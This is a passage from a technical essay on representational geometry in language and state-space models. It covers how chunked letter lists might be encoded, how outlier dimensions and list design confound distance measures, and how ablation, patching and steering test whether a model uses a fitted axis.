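State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state forward, so they seem to fit the assumption from brain studies better. In each layer, the update is

new state = decay · old state + write · input

A gate that depends on the current token sets the decay and the write strength. A high gate value nearly erases the old state and stores the new token, while a low value preserves the old state.

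Expanding this update over four letters gives a sum, as in the recurrent network. But Mamba has a separate state in every layer, so there is still no single state to examine. In Mamba-2, the decay within each head is one number per step, so it shrinks an older letter's contribution without rotating it. A letter's code in that state should therefore keep its direction, which resembles a fading slot more than the subspaces for age in Lei and colleagues' networks.

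In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, whereas models with a fixed-size state can't copy strings that exceed the state's capacity. This limit hardly matters for a nine-letter list. Specifying nine letters from an alphabet of 20 takes about 39 bits, and a state with hundreds of numbers can hold far more.

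Networks of the same size can differ in how well they store the right information. In Gong's comparison of small networks, an LSTM with a 512-dimensional state solved every n-back task up to n = 6, but a selective state-space model of the same size fell from a d′ of 8.2 to 2.9.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found a possible cause in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a person's name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models could have ignored every other entry, but they did poorly on long phone books. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

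Without that word, probes needed nearly 10 layers to identify the relevant entry reliably from its hidden state, and the gates reflected its relevance only several layers later. By then, many of the layers that mattered for storing the number had already processed it. When Yarden and colleagues raised the gates at the target's digits, accuracy became nearly perfect. The state therefore had enough capacity, but the models did not write the number into it strongly enough. A chunked list could fail in the same way, so a weak sequence code in a Mamba state might reflect poor gating rather than a lack of capacity.

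Hybrid models combine recurrent or state-space layers with attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled the attention layers in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. So when a hybrid has to recall a list, it may not get the list from its fixed-size state, even though that is the part of the model most like the state in a brain study. The models had trained with attention available, however, so the result doesn't rule out that the other layers could learn to retrieve.

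None of these experiments on fixed-size states measured the distances between places in a chunked list.

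## Unequal dimensions and confounded designs

A hidden state may contain 4,096 numbers, but the distance between two hidden states can depend almost entirely on three of them, so the measured geometry mostly reflects those three. Commas, shared words or chunks of equal length in the test lists can also produce a convincing chain, cluster or grid, even when the model does not represent the sequence that way.

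### A few numbers that outweigh the rest

The dot product in the formula for cosine distance sums one term per dimension, so a dimension whose average is far from zero adds a large positive term for almost every pair of vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect in the 768-dimensional hidden states of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension had an average of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two unrelated tokens both have the value 180 in that dimension, it adds 32,400 to their dot product and to each squared length. The other 767 dimensions add only about 460 to each squared length, so the cosine is about 0.99 even though the tokens are unrelated.

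A constant offset does not affect Euclidean distance, but a dimension with a very large variance distorts both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. To find out which dimensions made some pairs of tokens look more similar than others, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest contributors and recalculated the cosines. With one dimension removed, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones in XLNet's last layer and 5% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one dimension removed and 23% with three removed. The results for Euclidean distance were similar.

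These dimensions had much less influence on the models' predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. Distances measured in those layers would mostly have reflected dimensions that had little effect on what the model predicted.

### Outliers in newer models

Newer open models still have extreme values, but many occur at only a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these "massive activations" through Llama and Qwen models. In the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, they appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes them across model families, typically at the first token or at other tokens that carry little meaning.

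If a list opens the prompt, its first letter could therefore end up far from the other eight. A table in which item 1 is far from the other items, and those are equally close together, correlates at 0.35 with the chain hypothesis, 0.20 with the factorised one and zero with the cluster one. Putting text before the list makes such an outlier less likely.

Other outliers affect most tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked for last-layer dimensions that were extreme for at least half of their inputs. They found between 4 and 38 in each of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Setting all 38 in a Qwen model to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%. In Gemma and OPT, the same procedure lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the same number of random dimensions never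 changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

In most of the models, these dimensions favoured frequent words such as "the". This differs from the 2021 result for GPT-2 and XLNet, so a researcher can't assume that an outlying dimension is irrelevant to the output. Massive activations may also affect the output. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) held three such dimensions at zero or at their median throughout Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia. All three models then predicted text less well, although the test used only eight sequences.

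Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models and found that cosine fell behind mainly in models with unevenly spread variance. In the ten models with evenly spread variance, the best alternative's correlation with the correct labels was only 0.001 higher than cosine's. In the other nine, it was 0.055 higher on average and 0.067 higher in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's score in those nine models from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions left most of the alternatives' advantage in place.

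Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, shows how this could affect a comparison between models. The cosine tables for 21 emotions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 across five families of models, but the table for the base version of Gemma-3 1B had a correlation of only about 0.20 with any of them. Jeong attributes this to the model's anisotropy (how closely its vectors point in the same direction), which was 0.997. That can't be the full explanation, because Jeong subtracted the average emotion vector before calculating the cosines, which removes any offset the vectors share but leaves a dimension with a large variance in place. Jeong also points out that rescaling the finished table can't help, since a correlation ignores linear rescaling. Any correction therefore has to be made before the distances are calculated.

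### When standardising changes the winner

Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred correction was to standardise each dimension, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − meanᵢ) / SDᵢ

After this, cosine agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer, except some early layers of BERT. But standardising can also change which shape fits best. Suppose each of the nine items in the list K T B, R M F, L D S has a hidden state of only three numbers, (10t, c, p). The standard deviations of these numbers across the items are 25.8, 0.82 and 0.82. Dividing each number by its standard deviation changes the squared distances as follows.

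| Pair of items | Before standardising | After standardising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 101 | 1.65 |
| 3 and 4 | 105 | 7.65 |
| 1 and 4 | 901 | 2.85 |
| 1 and 9 | 6,408 | 21.6 |

Before standardisation, the distances correlate at 1.00 with the chain hypothesis and 0.63 with the factorised one. After standardisation, the correlations are 0.88 and 0.92, respectively. The angle between a step in chunk index and a step in within-chunk position grows from 6 to 78 degrees.

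If later layers don't use the first number, as XLNet seems not to use its largest dimension, the grid better describes what the model uses. The chain is the better description if later layers use only the first number. The standardised distances can't distinguish these cases, because they would be identical if the second and third numbers were a thousand times smaller.

Standardising treats every dimension as equally important. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that ignoring variance would replace one bias with another, because many components of a network's activity are noise. If the standard deviations are computed from the nine averages, a dimension that contains only traces of leftover letters gets as much weight as one that tracks position. Computing them from a large sample of ordinary text instead keeps dimensions that barely change with position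 small.

The correction also depends on the network's coordinate axes, whereas Euclidean distances don't change when the whole cloud rotates. If a step in chunk index is (1, 1) and a step in position is (1, −1), the two steps are perpendicular. Halving the first coordinate of each gives (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), whose lines meet at 53 degrees, so standardising can skew a perfect grid as well as reveal one.

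Removing the directions with the most variance is even riskier for ordered lists. If the nine averages form a straight chain, the first principal component lies along it, so removing that component removes the chain. It seems safer to identify outlying dimensions on unrelated text, then report the geometry with and without them. If the best-fitting shape changes, the distances alone don't support choosing one shape over the other.

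### Important features with little variance

Even without outliers, two features that matter equally for a network's task can explain very different amounts of variance in its representations. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to classify the same inputs in two ways, by a simple linear rule and by a complicated nonlinear one. It classified new inputs perfectly by both rules, but in the layer just before the output, the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one about 5%.

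This bias made RSA misleading, because networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The bias arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also represent a nonlinear feature in several forms that no linear map converts into one another, so two networks may compute the same thing with different geometries. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the original study, also found biases from how common a feature was in the data and where it occurred in the input.

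A chunked list could produce the same imbalance if within-chunk position is harder to compute than the chunk index. Position could then lie along a low-variance axis, making a perpendicular grid look like a chain or a cluster. It could still be important to the model despite accounting for little of the variance.

### What imitates each shape

The design of the lists can cause errors that no choice of distance will fix. The table pairs the main confounds with controls.

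| Confound | Shape it imitates | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Chain | Start the same list at different points in the prompt |
| Causal masking | Chain | Give the same lists to untrained copies of the model |
| Commas and line breaks | Cluster | Keep the separators but move them away from the chunk boundaries |
| Shared words or themes | Cluster | Rotate items through all places and shuffle the order of the chunks |
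| Chunks of fixed length | Factorised | Vary the chunk lengths |
| Similar next tokens | Factorised | Follow every item with the same separator |

GPT-2 encodes position by adding a learned vector for each place in the text before the first layer. If neighbouring positions have similar vectors, any nine consecutive tokens will form a chain, whether or not the model represents them as a list. Averaging over prompts with different openings doesn't remove this confound, because item 9 still comes eight places after item 1. Comparing the same list at two starting places is more useful. If a list without separators starts four tokens later, its first item occupies the place where the fifth item used to be. Those two items would have similar representations under a code for place in the text, but not under a code for place in the list.

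Causal masking can produce a chain even without position encoding, because later items have more text to attend to. Suppose an attention head in an untrained network spreads its attention evenly, and ten tokens of instructions come before the list. At item t, the letters receive t/(10 + t) of the attention and the instructions receive the rest. The letters' share rises from 9% at item 1 to 47% at item 9. Averaged over many lists, the head's outputs therefore lie in list order on a straight line from the average instruction vector to the average letter vector. The first step along this line is 2.6 times as long as the last.

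An untrained copy of the model has the same masking, so a researcher can measure its distances and include them as a predictor in the regression. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control on brain scans of 102 adults learning an artificial language. The study modelled the distances between brain responses using distance tables from small trained transformers, and controlled for an untrained model, stimulus length and experimental block. The transformer trained to predict the next token still explained the largest unique share of the brain distances at the group level.

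The untrained table can account for shared words as well as masking, because an untrained network gives a repeated word the same random vector each time and so tends to place sentences with shared words close together. But it can't show how training changed the position signal. Training might strengthen the gradient along the text, and a regression could then attribute the stronger gradient to the untrained table even if the model uses it. Several untrained copies would be better than one, because each is a single random draw.

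Punctuation can produce clusters because it divides the list in the same way as the chunks do. In K T B, R M F, L D S, the first three letters come after no commas, the next three after one and the last three after two. A model that represents how many commas have appeared will therefore separate the groups, even if it doesn't otherwise represent them. An experiment could test this by defining groups of three in the instructions and placing the commas elsewhere, as in K T, B R M F, L D S. The clusters would follow the commas if they reflect punctuation, or the instructions if they reflect the intended groups.

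Shared words and themes need a different test, which is to reorder the chunks. If K, T and B cluster because of something about those letters, the cluster will move with them when the list becomes R M F, K T B, L D S. If the cluster belongs to the first chunk, whatever its contents, R, M and F will occupy it instead. The test works only if the same analysis includes lists in both orders, so that the researcher can compare the same letters in different chunks.

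Word overlap causes a similar problem when researchers compare brains with language models. Most pairs of sentences use different words, so a model that averages word vectors can match many of the distances between sentences in the brain data while ignoring word order. Researchers can address this by writing pairs of sentences with the same words, such as "the nurse thanked the pilot" and "the pilot thanked the nurse", and analysing these pairs separately. Averaging the word vectors puts both sentences at the same point, so a model can match a brain that distinguishes them only if the model represents who did what.

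When all chunks have the same length, a model that ignores chunk boundaries can appear to have a factorised code, because an item's overall place determines its position within its chunk. Suppose a model combines a steady count with a wave that repeats every three items, and neither responds to chunk boundaries. If the count adds (Δt/3)² to each squared distance and the wave adds 6 whenever two items are at different points in the cycle, the distances correlate at 0.63 with the factorised hypothesis, 0.50 with the chain and zero with the cluster. Varying the chunk lengths distinguishes this model from one with a true position code, which restarts at each boundary while the wave keeps repeating every three items.

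### The next token shapes the geometry too

A language model's last layers prepare its prediction, so two items can have similar representations there because the same token is likely to follow them. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this effect in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, every input had a colour and a shape, and each of the eight combinations had its own output label. Each input also contained a unique code, so no input occurred with two different labels.

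Zhao and colleagues compared the last layer's similarities at different points in training with two hypothesis tables. One table gave the number of attributes that two inputs shared. The other depended only on whether they had the same label, so inputs with different labels were all equally dissimilar. Early in training, the layer's similarities closely matched the first table, with correlations near 1 for some models. Later, they matched it less closely and moved towards the second. This means the averages for the eight labels moved from a factorised arrangement of colour and shape, with no order among the colours or the shapes, towards the unstructured candidate shape.

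The tables overlap because inputs with the same label also share both attributes. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without same-label pairs and still found the early structure. The pattern also appeared in a language with nested phrases, in which a token's place in the tree determined which category of word came last. In that language, the narrowest models kept more of the early structure.

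These networks trained on the same small data sets thousands of times, while large language models train on most of their text only once or a few times. A pretrained model may therefore never reach the late stage. The broader result still shows that the prediction target can reshape a geometry while the input stays the same. It is also a reason to look beyond the last layer, since Zhao and colleagues found that the geometry based on labels was generally strongest near the output and that the shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers.

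In the nine-letter list, a comma follows B and F, and a full stop might follow S. The last layer might separate only these three items from the other six, because punctuation comes next. The distances would then correlate at 0.42 with the factorised hypothesis and at about zero with the chain. Putting the same separator after every letter and describing the groups in the instructions would make the next token equally predictable throughout the list. Evidence that the model encodes position within a chunk would be much more convincing if it still held after this change.

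### From describing a geometry to showing that the model uses it

For a geometry, the kind of follow-up experiment that Lindsay recommends is to change the hidden state along a fitted axis and observe the output. Let û be a vector of length 1 along the within-chunk position axis, and let h be the hidden state at one letter. The three common interventions are:

| Intervention | New hidden state | Effect |
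|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − ((h − m) · û)û | Sets the position component to its average |
| Patching | h + ((h* − h) · û)û | Copies the position component from another hidden state |
| Steering | h + αû | Pushes the hidden state along the axis |

Here m is the average hidden state, h* is a hidden state from another item or list, and α sets the strength of the push.

Ablation tests whether the model depends on the information along the axis. Replacing the value there with its average is usually safer than setting it to zero, particularly for an outlier dimension. Setting XLNet's largest dimension to zero moves it 180 units from its usual value, so any damage could come from the abnormal activation rather than from lost information. If ablation has no effect, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

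A drop in accuracy after ablating the position axis doesn't reveal the shape either. On a chain, the position axis is also the chunk axis, so the ablation removes both. In the equal mixture of chain and grid, where the axes are 48 degrees apart, it removes 45% of the squared length of a chunk step. On a true grid, it leaves the chunk step intact. Testing the model on both chunk and position after the ablation helps distinguish these cases. If only the answers about position get worse, and the two questions were equally hard before the ablation, that supports separate axes.

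Patching keeps the component within its normal range and allows a more specific prediction. If M receives the position component of a first letter, the model should treat M as the first letter of its group. But a component copied from the last letter of a chunk may also carry other information, such as the prediction of a comma. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because attention in an earlier layer may already have copied the original position to later tokens.

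Steering can test values beyond those that normally occur. For example, we can add three steps of within-chunk position to R, the first letter of the second group. On a chain, this moves R to the place of L, the first letter of the third group, and the model should now assign R to that group. On a grid, this moves R to a fourth position in the second group, which the list doesn't have. It's unclear from the grid what the model will do with a fourth position, but it should still assign R to the second group. A strong push can also change the output through a direction that the model rarely uses, so the effect should grow smoothly from small values of α and be much smaller for random directions.

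Interventions are also subject to the biases of the method used to choose the axis. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually intervene on features they found with PCA, regression or clustering, which favour features with high variance. The intervention can then confirm that an easy feature matters while researchers miss a harder one. A strong intervention may also overwhelm the other features and make the chosen one look like the only cause.

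Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation is correct, but its intermediate values look meaningless without the key. They consider this impractically slow for most purposes, and trained networks usually have more readable codes. But it shows that a system can use chunk index and within-chunk position without arranging them in a shape that would show up in a table of distances. If none of the candidate shapes fits, the model may still be tracking the chunks, and the best evidence would then come from its answers to questions that require both numbers.
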